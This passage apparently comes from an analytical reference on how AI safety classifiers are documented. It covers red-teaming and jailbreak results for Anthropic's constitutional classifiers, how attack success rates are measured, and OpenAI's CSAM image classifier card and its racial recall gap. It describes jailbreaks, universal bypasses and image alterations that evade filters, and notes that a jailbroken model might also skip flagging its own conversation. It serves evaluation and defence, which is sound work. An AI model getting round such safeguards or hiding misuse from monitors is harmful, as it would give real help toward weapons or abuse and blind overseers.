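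These results also show that higher recall came with more refusals of benign requests, which OpenAI's table for GPT-5.6 can't reveal because it reports only recall. Suppose a biology service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and SecureBio's rates apply. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests and refuse about 366 more benign ones.

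## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the reporting of attack success

OpenAI's cards mostly report how its filters perform on fixed sets of test items. Anthropic has published more about how filters perform when people spend weeks trying to get past them. Its constitutional classifiers are meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI's biology monitors, they are available only as part of the product.

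The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules that list permitted and forbidden content. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write permitted and forbidden requests and answers, varied them by translation, paraphrase and other means, and trained the classifiers on the results. If Anthropic changes the rules, it can generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

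In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's input and another read Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with classifiers that judge each answer together with the request. Their final version, which they call production-grade, has two stages. A check on Claude's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of the scores from both stages.

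### Which classifier the 2025 figures describe

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports more than 3,000 hours of red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system), a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on ordinary traffic, and a 23.7% increase in computing. The red teamers attacked an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a chatbot in practical use. The other two figures describe a later classifier.

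The other two figures describe a later classifier that covered only chemical weapons, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. An adopter can't expect both the prototype's resistance to human attackers and the later classifier's low refusal rate, because no classifier in the paper showed both.

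The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals also comes from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sharma and colleagues add that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry tutor should expect a larger increase.

### Four systems in the 2026 paper

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems, including their rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

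| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

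The production-grade version adds much less computing than the rebuilt design. If the rebuilt design added about as much as the original (23.7%), the production-grade version would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that figure was an increase in refusals for a different classifier. Their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured these rates at different times and with different Claude models, so small differences may mean little. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, correctly or not, so an adopter with similar traffic can treat it as a maximum of 50 wrong refusals per 100,000 queries.

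The discovery rate alone is weak evidence that the final version resists attacks better than its predecessors. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

A rate per 1,000 queries can also make an attack sound much harder than it is. The person who found the one success in 198,000 queries reported needing 30 hours. Participants averaged about 114 queries per hour, so many of them probably used scripts. Adopters should consider the time an attack takes, because a determined attacker would.

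### What an attack success rate has to state

Anthropic's papers contain at least three different tests of whether attacks succeed, and their results are not comparable.

| | People, 2025 | Automated, 2025 | People, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants in a bounty programme | Software combining known and new jailbreaks | Bounty participants, number not given |
| Access and help | Queries to the guarded model, a description of the system, feedback and usually one retry | None needed | Queries to the guarded model, sample questions and marking schemes |
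| Effort | About 4,720 hours, 113 reports | 5,681 attempts of kinds kept out of training | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries |
| What counted as success | Half the detail of an unguarded model, on all ten questions | A quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, at least two of them harmful | Half the detail, on more than five of eight questions |
| Classifier tested | Prototype refusing about 44% of traffic | Chemical-weapons version adding 0.38 points | Production-grade version refusing 0.05% |
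| Result | No success | Under 5% succeeded | One success |

An attack success rate can differ several-fold depending on which attempts the developer counts. Without any classifier, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts in a sample from the 2025 bounty programme and 86% of those in the automated test. The bounty participants had often reworded the questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the automated test, Anthropic had removed prompts that didn't work on an unguarded model.

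The prototype reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5%. The later classifier reduced it from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's public summary of the research. The prototype therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the later classifier about 95%. Someone who saw only 0.5% and 4.4% would think the prototype was almost nine times as secure, so a developer should also report the success rate without the classifier.

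Who the attackers are matters at least as much. In the bounty programme for the two-stage version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all the target questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In an account of its collaboration with the US and British governments' AI testing institutes, Anthropic reported that they had also found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards. Davies, whose team has tested most of the leading developers' models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had eventually succeeded against all of them, although the work was getting much harder.

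More recently, Anthropic compared an automated attacker it had built with the best human entries in its April to September 2026 bounty programmes for biology classifiers. The October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that, across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty participants had weeks to months. The update doesn't give an attack success rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 attacks would have been useful to a criminal. It does show that a clean result from a bounty programme may reflect the limits of the participants.

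Developers and attackers also disagree about what counts as success. After someone reported a way round the cybersecurity filter of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) replied that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work that several other models could do. It called the case borderline but trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour. SecurityWeek reported another dispute, in which a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic answered that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack.

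That definition is reasonable for judging danger, but a company that has promised its customers a filter may care about lesser failures too. One solution is to report successes by severity. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale that rates cyber jailbreaks by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that gets a model to find an old, well-known software flaw scores zero if every scanner already detects it.

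The word "universal" needs a definition. Sharma and colleagues required a method to work on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, but Cunningham and colleagues cite their definition as requiring only "a majority". By the second definition, the one high-risk attack on the production-grade version would count as universal, because it got answers to at least six of the eight questions. When Cunningham and colleagues claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak, they mean one that gets answers to all eight.

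A classifier's attack success rate also depends on whether it saw similar attacks in training. The 2025 automated test kept whole types of attack out of the training data. In one 2026 experiment, the researchers tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had never used for training. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. This makes the result look better than it would on new attacks, though probably only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well. The attacks were also recordings, so nobody could adapt them to the classifier being tested.

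### What no success in 300 attempts shows

Suppose a developer reports that 300 attempts to get past a classifier all failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true success rate of an attack is 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers conventionally use a cutoff of 5%, so they treat 1% as the highest success rate compatible with 300 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

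A 1% attack success rate is not very reassuring, since an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers look at what the classifier blocked, change something and try again. The 301st attempt may therefore have a much better chance than the first. An attacker who fails 299 times and then finds a reliable method has a measured success rate of 0.3%, but could succeed almost every time from then on by repeating that method.

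Attempts can also resemble each other too closely. If the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas with thirty minor variations each, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results. Even if all ten ideas tested fail, as many as 26% of such ideas in general could still work.

Attack success is better measured per person than per query, because different people's work is closer to independent. In 2025, none of about 183 active participants got past the prototype on all ten questions. If they had worked separately and for similar lengths of time, up to about 1.6% of similar people could still succeed. This limit doesn't apply to better attackers or to the same people with more time.

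The 2025 result also excludes an apparent success, a report that seemed to answer all the questions. An implementation error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an adopter's users would still have received the text, so a system card should count such a case.

### What reaches customers

Most of the detailed figures are in research papers on particular versions of the classifiers, but customers are more likely to read system cards, launch announcements and help pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of safeguards alongside capabilities, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment. In February 2026, Anthropic also published a separate risk report with a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how the company fixes them, so a customer interested in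 attacks has to read both documents.

Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that, at launch, an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and that the fallback rate, the share of requests flagged and sent to a weaker model, was below 5%. By the shortcut above, the bounty result would be weak evidence if only a few dozen people did the work. The 0.05% in the research paper doesn't apply to Fable 5's classifiers, which cover more subjects, including cybersecurity. A company that planned around that older figure would expect 50 interruptions per 100,000 requests, but a rate just below 5% would mean nearly 5,000.

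Anthropic's page on Fable 5's cyber safeguards is unusually specific about what the classifiers should block. It sorts uses into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which they also block for now.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks "a large fraction".
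- Benign uses, such as secure coding and log analysis, where any block is probably a false positive.

A security company can see from this list that Fable 5 won't help with its penetration tests, but it can't estimate how often the classifier will interrupt its log analysis because the page gives no error rates. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin" and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but it doesn't quantify the margin.

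The margin can also change after launch. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to trigger on "many fewer" benign requests. A laboratory that had tested the model in its first week would have needed to retest it. If Anthropic had published the false positive rate before and after the change, along with the effect on recall, the laboratory could have judged whether retesting was worthwhile.

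The August 2026 risk report disclosed a failure that no attack success rate would have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biology classifiers, because the traffic was labeled for internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

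Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That conclusion depends partly on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Adopters need to know what share of traffic a filter screens, because attackers who find the unscreened part don't have to get past the filter.

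Discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the UK AI Security Institute seemed to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This is another reason to name the attackers when reporting a result.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic published a post on self-assessment, in which Claude itself flags conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

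The 78% measures agreement with another model. If both models miss the same harmful conversations, the true share caught will be lower than 78%. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's image tests.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking users, because it is twenty times the share of traffic that the production-grade classifiers refuse. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 100 of 100,000 conversations. Claude would flag 78 of those and about 999 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. Claude's flags could still be used to choose conversations for a second model to examine with little extra compute, especially since Claude misses few of the high-priority ones. None of these percentages is an attack success rate, because someone who can get Claude to help with a harmful task might also get it not to flag the conversation.

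### What a developer can safely keep secret

Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method for that reason, and Anthropic redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections. Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern the company can read the full roadmap, but customers cannot.

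The case for secrecy is strongest for specific weaknesses. If a developer published the prompts that got through, or revealed that its filter has poor recall on a certain subject or language, attackers could start there. Fixing a weakness can take months, and for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, even one successful attack may be unacceptable. Cunningham and colleagues described the weaknesses of the 2025 design in the same paper that introduced its replacements, and other developers could likewise wait to disclose a weakness until they have fixed it.

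The case for withholding thresholds is weaker. Knowing that a filter blocks everything above 0.7 doesn't help an attacker much unless they can also see the scores, and Claude's users can't. Exact thresholds don't help customers much either, since they can't see the scores or change the setting. Customers need to know the threshold's effect, which a developer can report without giving the number. For several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so readers can tell how strict the setting was.

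Most of the other figures an adopter needs would also be of little use to an attacker: the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, the overall recall on attacks kept out of training, the share of traffic screened, and the date of the version tested. The same is true of the number of attackers in a test, their access, their hours of work, the standard for success, and the number of successes. Anthropic has published many of these figures in its papers, including those for the system it developed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it evidently considers them safe to release.

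Whether to publish results by category is harder to decide, because a weak category interests attackers as much as it does customers. The developer could publish the range of results without identifying the weakest category. In the 2025 bounty programme, for example, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest. A customer who knows how wide the range is can at least ask the developer privately about the subjects that matter to it.

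## OpenAI's model card for a child-abuse image classifier

Anthropic's customers can at least read research papers about the filters they rely on, but until November 2026, companies that screened uploads for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had almost no documentation for their classifiers. In April, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting previously uncatalogued abuse images, and none had a public model card. Most platforms that disclosed their classifier used either Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API.

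OpenAI (2026) published the first such card, the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, on November 16, the day it released the classifier. The card has sections on the training data, tests on stored images and on live traffic, results by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations.

### Why no developer had gone first

François and colleagues attribute the earlier lack of documentation mainly to economics. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who need reliable information to choose between them, so documentation became a selling point. The market for CSAM detection is tiny. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, dominates hash matching. The few firms that offer classifiers for new images have few customers, who would find it costly to switch, so these firms gain little by publishing their error rates.

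Test data are another obstacle, because possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries and labeling them reliably requires experts. A company can try Llama Guard 4 on a few thousand of its own messages, but it can't lawfully assemble a test set of abuse images, so it depends on the developer's figures far more than adopters of most other safety classifiers do.

François and colleagues also describe a "tragedy of first movers". Suppose one vendor publishes a recall of 85%. Critics can point out that it misses 15% of abuse images, and nobody can show that a rival misses 30%, because the rival has published nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear legal liability as well as criticism. Each vendor therefore has a reason to wait for the others to publish first, and if they all wait, adopters have no published figures for any of them.

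Commercial incentives may help explain why OpenAI published a model card first. OpenAI gives the classifier away and makes its money elsewhere, so an embarrassing performance figure would hurt it less than it would hurt a firm that sells detection. But Google also offers its classifier free and had not published a card, so these incentives can't be the whole explanation.

Without a card, adopters often can't tell how a classifier works. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images. Others avoid handling illegal material by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flag an image only when both models give a positive result. The second design fails on any image that lacks the cues one of the models needs, such as a visible face. It also misses more images than either model would alone. If the nudity detector catches 95% of the relevant images and the age estimator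 85%, and their errors are independent, the combination catches 81%. If the age estimator is less accurate for one ethnic group, the combined classifier will be too.

Classifiers for grooming (building a child's trust in order to abuse them) and self-harm are no better documented, according to François and colleagues. A grooming detector trained on English conversations might miss grooming in another language or in new slang. A self-harm classifier that is too sensitive puts young people looking for support under surveillance, while one that isn't sensitive enough misses emergencies. Adopters can't tell from a sales brochure which of these problems a classifier has.

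### Two objections to disclosure

Some people in the field worry that offenders would use published weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that most cybersecurity experts think relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good. Attackers find weaknesses on their own, so defenders do better to build several layers of protection.

That reply works well for error rates. An offender can't learn how to alter a picture so that it passes from the classifier's recall on AI-generated images, but could from a list of successful alterations. Developers of chatbot filters can make much the same distinction. The reply is less convincing for gaps in coverage. If a developer admits that it has not tested its classifier on video, an offender might switch to video, but adopters can close the gap only if they know about it. OpenAI's developer guide lists Thorn's and Google's classifiers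 as options for new videos, and a YouTube tool for matching known ones.

The other objection is that no shared benchmark exists, so published figures would not be comparable. François and colleagues answer that developers can report the tests they have run, describe the test data as far as the law allows, and state the limits of each measure. For an adopter who must soon pick a threshold, imperfect figures are much better than none. They are less useful for choosing between vendors, as the two test sets behind Meta's Llama Guard cards showed.

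### Training and test data from past cases

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on data from past cases, under controlled access. This solved the legal problem that stops most developers and all ordinary adopters from running such tests. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the card also describes the classifier's architecture, defines its categories, and discusses in detail the trade-off between precision and recall. According to ROOST, the card covers performance on photographs and AI-generated images.

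Past cases are probably the best test data available, but they include only images that someone found. Images that moderators and earlier tools overlooked are bound to be underrepresented, so recall on past cases may overstate recall on everything in circulation.

Training and testing a classifier on images from the same source can also make it seem more accurate than it is. The card has a section on deduplication, the removal of copies, which matters because a near-copy of a training image is easy to recognise. Deduplication doesn't remove subtler similarities, such as the image sizes and compression typical of one archive. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently.

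### Why precision differs between stored images and live traffic

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on stored images kept out of training, and online, on images users had uploaded. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can differ greatly between the two settings. The main reason is the prevalence of abuse images, which is extremely low on most services.

Suppose a CSAM classifier has a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the rate in this reference's first example.

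| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| Half | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

If a start-up saw a score of 99.9% in a vendor's offline test and automatically reported every flagged image, it could report about a dozen innocent images for every abusive one.

The acceptable images also differ, so an offline test made up mostly of landscapes and office scenes would understate the false positive rate on a service where parents upload holiday pictures.

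Recall is much harder to measure online than precision. Reviewers already look at the flagged images, so they can count how many are abusive, but nobody looks at the unflagged images, which include the misses. With the classifier above and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a million uploads would contain 100 abusive images, and the classifier would miss 13 of them. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged images would contain an average of about 0.13 missed images. Adopters therefore have to rely on offline tests for recall, even though they should prefer online tests for precision.

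### What 48% fewer flags implies

In the online evaluation, the classifier raised an estimated 48% fewer flags than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images were uploads to ChatGPT and warns that other services may see different results.

That estimate sets an upper limit on the existing tool's precision. For every 1,000 images the existing tool flagged, the new one would flag 520. If both find the same number of abusive images, that number is at most 520, so at least 48% of the existing tool's flags were wrong.

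The number of wrong flags therefore falls by at least 48%, and possibly by much more. The table shows three cases that fit OpenAI's result.

| Precision, existing tool | Precision, new classifier | Wrong flags per 1,000 old flags | Reduction in wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 950 → 470 | 51% |
| 25% | 48% | 750 → 270 | 64% |
| 45% | 87% | 550 → 70 | 87% |

In the first case, reviewers still look at about nine innocent images for every abusive one. In the last case, nearly every flag is correct, and a service could use a much smaller review team.

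Two classifiers can find about the same number of abusive images without finding the same ones. OpenAI was already running Thorn's classifier on uploads before this release, though the "existing tool" in the comparison may have been a different one. A platform that already pays for one classifier needs to know how many of the same images both would find before it decides whether to replace it or run both.

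The overlap would also allow a rough estimate of recall on live traffic, which a single classifier's results can't provide. Suppose two classifiers each find 400 abusive images, and 320 of these are the same. The second classifier has found 80% of the first one's images. If their errors are independent, it should also find 80% of all the abusive images, so there are about 500 in total. Running both would catch 480 of them, or 96%. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For classifiers, it probably overestimates recall, because two classifiers tend to miss the same difficult images, which makes the estimated total too low.

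### Tests by three partners

Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Newsroom America reports one result from each, and they measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision above a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | A mixture of precision and the company's rules on bans |
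| SafetyKit, which sells content-review tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of material |

The 90% and 72% in the table are not the classifier's overall recall and precision. SafetyKit's 90% covers only drawings and animations, and the number of wrong flags is not given. fal's 72% leaves out flags with lower scores, which are presumably less often correct.

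The gap between 72% and one in four shows how much adopters' results could vary. At fal's precision, a team would review about 139 flagged images to find 100 abusive ones. At invideo AI, it would review 400, if bans there corresponded to confirmed abuse. The difference could come from different thresholds, different prevalences of abuse, or a company warning some users before banning them.

The number of cases reviewed also matters. If fal's reviewers had checked only 25 flags and confirmed 18, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%.

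### Results by race

The card breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal's recall, the share of abuse images it caught, was about 61.3% for images tagged as showing Black children and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of the other groups.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 abusive images, 150 of them of Black children, and that recall for everyone else is 87%, near the middle of the reported range. The classifier misses 58 images of Black children and about 110 of other children. Black children appear in 15% of the abusive images but 34% of the missed ones. The overall recall is 83%, which probably wouldn't raise concern.

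Where users or victims come mainly from one group, the overall figure could be badly wrong. A platform with users mostly in West Africa might plan for 83% recall and get closer to 61%. The 61% figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI's groups follow US racial categories, which, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, don't measure physical appearance.

### How much the number of images matters

The uncertainty in the 61.3% figure depends on how many images carried the tag. The smallest number that can produce this percentage is 31, with 19 of them flagged. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for 31 images and for three larger samples.

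| Images tagged Black | Flagged | Range for the true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 19 | 44% to 76% |
| 75 | 46 | 50% to 72% |
| 300 | 184 | 56% to 67% |
| 3,000 | 1,839 | 60% to 63% |

Even with only 31 images, the top of the range is below 84.5%, the lowest figure for any other group. The other groups' figures also have margins of error, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because with a sample of 31 images, the classifier could be missing anywhere from a quarter to more than half of the abuse images of Black children.

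These ranges assume that the images are independent, and images from past cases may not be. A case can include many images of the same child in the same place, which the classifier tends to catch or miss together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of images per case and ρ is the correlation between results within a case. If 300 images came from 30 cases, with ten images each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor would be 3.7. The 300 images would then be worth about 81 independent ones, and the range would be nearly as wide as in the second row. A card should therefore give the number of cases or children in each group as well as the number of images.

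Mistakes in the tags could also distort the measured gap. If 10% of the images tagged Black actually show children from groups for which recall is 87%, recall on the other 90% must be about 58%, and the published figure would understate the problem. Tagging errors could also exaggerate the gap. If whoever tagged the images tended to choose "Black" for dark, blurry pictures, and the classifier does badly on such pictures of anyone, part of the gap would come from image quality.

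### What an adopter can do about the gap

A service that adopts the classifier can't set a lower threshold only for images of Black children, because it doesn't know who is in an image before someone looks at it. It can lower the threshold for everyone, but the classifier will then wrongly flag more images that don't show abuse.

To estimate that drawback, we assume the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for abuse images of Black children shifted towards lower scores. At the current threshold, recall is 87% for other children and 61% for Black children. We also assume a false positive rate of 0.1% at that threshold.

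| | Recall, other children | Recall, Black children | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 87% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 79% | 0.5% |
| Threshold that brings Black children to 87% | 98% | 87% | 1.2% |

In the last row, the service catches abuse of Black children as often as it now catches abuse of other children, but wrong flags rise from 1,000 to about 12,000 per million acceptable uploads. A small service might accept that, while a large platform would probably need a second model to sort the flags before people see them.

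The ratio of misses between groups gets worse as the threshold falls. At the current threshold, the classifier misses images of Black children three times as often, and in the last row more than five times as often. The lower threshold still protects every group better, so the worse ratio is not a reason to keep the higher one. An adopter who compares two classifiers by that ratio alone could pick the one that misses more children in every group.

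Only the developer can remove the cause of this weakness, and Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI should be expected to investigate it and show an improvement. An obvious possible cause is that the training data had too few images of Black children. If earlier tools had the same weakness, fewer such images would have reached NCMEC's case files, so classifiers trained on those files would have had too few examples. OpenAI and NCMEC could test this hypothesis by comparing recall before and after adding images of Black children.

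### Earlier evidence on image filters

Similar problems have turned up in filters for ordinary sexual content. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three open classifiers for "not safe for work" images, including the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion v1.5, a popular image generator. They ran the classifiers on two collections of acceptable photographs with people in them and, for comparison, on 11,685 photographs without people.

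One of the three classifiers, which the nonprofit LAION had supplied with its image dataset, wrongly flagged only one photograph without people but 7.5% of the photographs in one collection with people. All three classifiers flagged women more often than men. For the LAION classifier, the difference in that collection was 17.9 percentage points, which, given the numbers of women and men, implies false positive rates of about 19% for women and 1% for men. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing everyday things such as eating or playing sport.

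The classifiers also wrongly flagged younger people more often than older people, and people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. The skin-tone result is compatible with OpenAI's apparently opposite result, because a classifier that gives lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people will wrongly flag fewer of their innocent pictures and miss more of the harmful ones. The researchers could not check for misses because they had no properly labelled set of explicit images.

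The studies cover different classifiers and different content, so this pattern may be a coincidence. It still shows why a card needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate for each group. A filter with a low false positive rate for Black users could look fair, or even favorable to them, if nobody measured how much abuse it missed.

These filters are old, and current ones may have different error rates. But outsiders could carry out the audit and publish the results because it used legal photographs and open classifiers. Adopters of a CSAM classifier can repeat the false-positive test on their own innocent images, but they need the developer or NCMEC for the false-negative test.

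### Intended uses and stated limits

OpenAI's classifier scores each image by how likely it is to show child sexual abuse. AiSeek reports that OpenAI does not regard a score as proof and wants experts to review the images.

The classifier also has a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier with such a signal. Reviewers can use the signal to decide what to look at first, since a photograph may show a child who is in danger now. The worst mistake would be to mark a real photograph as AI-generated and move it down the queue. To use the signal this way, an adopter needs to know what share of real photographs it marks as AI-generated, which recall on AI-generated images does not measure.

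ROOST lists three limits that OpenAI states in the card:

- The classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, as well as on some demographic groups.
- OpenAI has not tested it on video.
- Precision on stored test images doesn't predict precision on a live service.

An adopter can act on each of these. A messaging service for families with babies might send more borderline images to reviewers. A video platform could test the classifier on still frames, but it shouldn't assume that recall will be the same as on images. Checking more frames per video makes the classifier more likely to catch an abusive video, but also more likely to flag an innocent one. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent images and its errors are independent across frames, checking 300 frames per video will flag about 26% of innocent videos. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so the real figure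 would be lower, but probably still far above 0.1%.

If the classifier does worse on the youngest children and worse on Black children, it may do worst on very young Black children. Separate results for age and race can't show whether it does, which is why Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of factors in the original model cards paper.

### No section on attacks or calibration

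The card has no section on deliberate attacks or calibration, though both matter for this classifier. Offenders have a strong motive to alter images until they pass, and slight alterations more than tripled the share of harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe. Unlike Llama Guard, OpenAI's classifier is available only to approved organisations, so an offender can't download a copy and practise on it, but they could still learn from which uploads a platform blocks.

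OpenAI or NCMEC could publish the results of an attack test without revealing the attack methods. They could alter a set of known abuse images in several ways, keep the alterations private, and report recall before and after. If recall fell from 87% to 80%, an adopter could accept the risk. If it fell to 30%, the adopter would know to treat the classifier as a tool against careless offenders and to look for other signs of abuse, such as user reports.

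Calibration matters because review teams use the scores to set thresholds and plan their work. Calibration depends on prevalence, so OpenAI could report it only for its own traffic. Adopters can measure it on their own traffic by recording what reviewers decide at each score.

### How the field responded

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card and credited OpenAI with making the racial gap visible. They argued that other classifiers probably have similar gaps, and that no one can check because their developers publish no cards. They have an interest in the success of model cards, since Mitchell helped invent them and François is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch. But they also republished the card's most damaging number where far more people would see it.

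OpenAI's card now gives other developers a figure to compare themselves with, which removes part of the first-mover problem. A vendor whose classifier has 80% recall for Black children has a result to advertise, while a vendor with 50% recall has more reason than before to keep quiet. Adopters may therefore be able to infer a little more from a vendor's silence. It would be rash to conclude that OpenAI's classifier is the most biased because it is the only one with a published gap.

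ROOST is using Coop, its free review console, to try to put some pressure on developers to disclose more. Coop displays a model card for every outside classifier an organisation can connect, including Google's, and leaves the fields blank if the developer has published nothing. A team choosing a classifier sees the blanks next to OpenAI's figures. The pressure is mild, and large vendors that sell directly to platforms may not care, but without the blanks, small organisations with no safety staff would have no reason to ask about the missing information.

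ROOST has also begun a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by its scientific fellow Rebecca Portnoff. An independent study would be especially useful for comparing classifiers, because developers' own cards will rarely use the same images. ROOST warns against judging a classifier's accuracy by the number of reports to hotlines, which may rise as more organisations get detection tools even if the amount of abuse material doesn't.

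### Closed evaluation servers

In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent testing of CSAM classifiers. François and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this without giving anyone illegal images. A trusted organisation, such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (a British hotline for reporting abuse images), would keep a test set of verified material on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers to be run on the server and receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a standard format ready for a model card. Hospitals already let researchers analyse confidential medical records in a similar way.

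The proposal would address the objection about benchmarks and solve much of the first-mover problem, since every vendor could publish on the same day. Several details would determine how far adopters could trust the results.

The test set would also need acceptable images, including difficult ones such as family photographs and legal adult content, to measure false positive rates.

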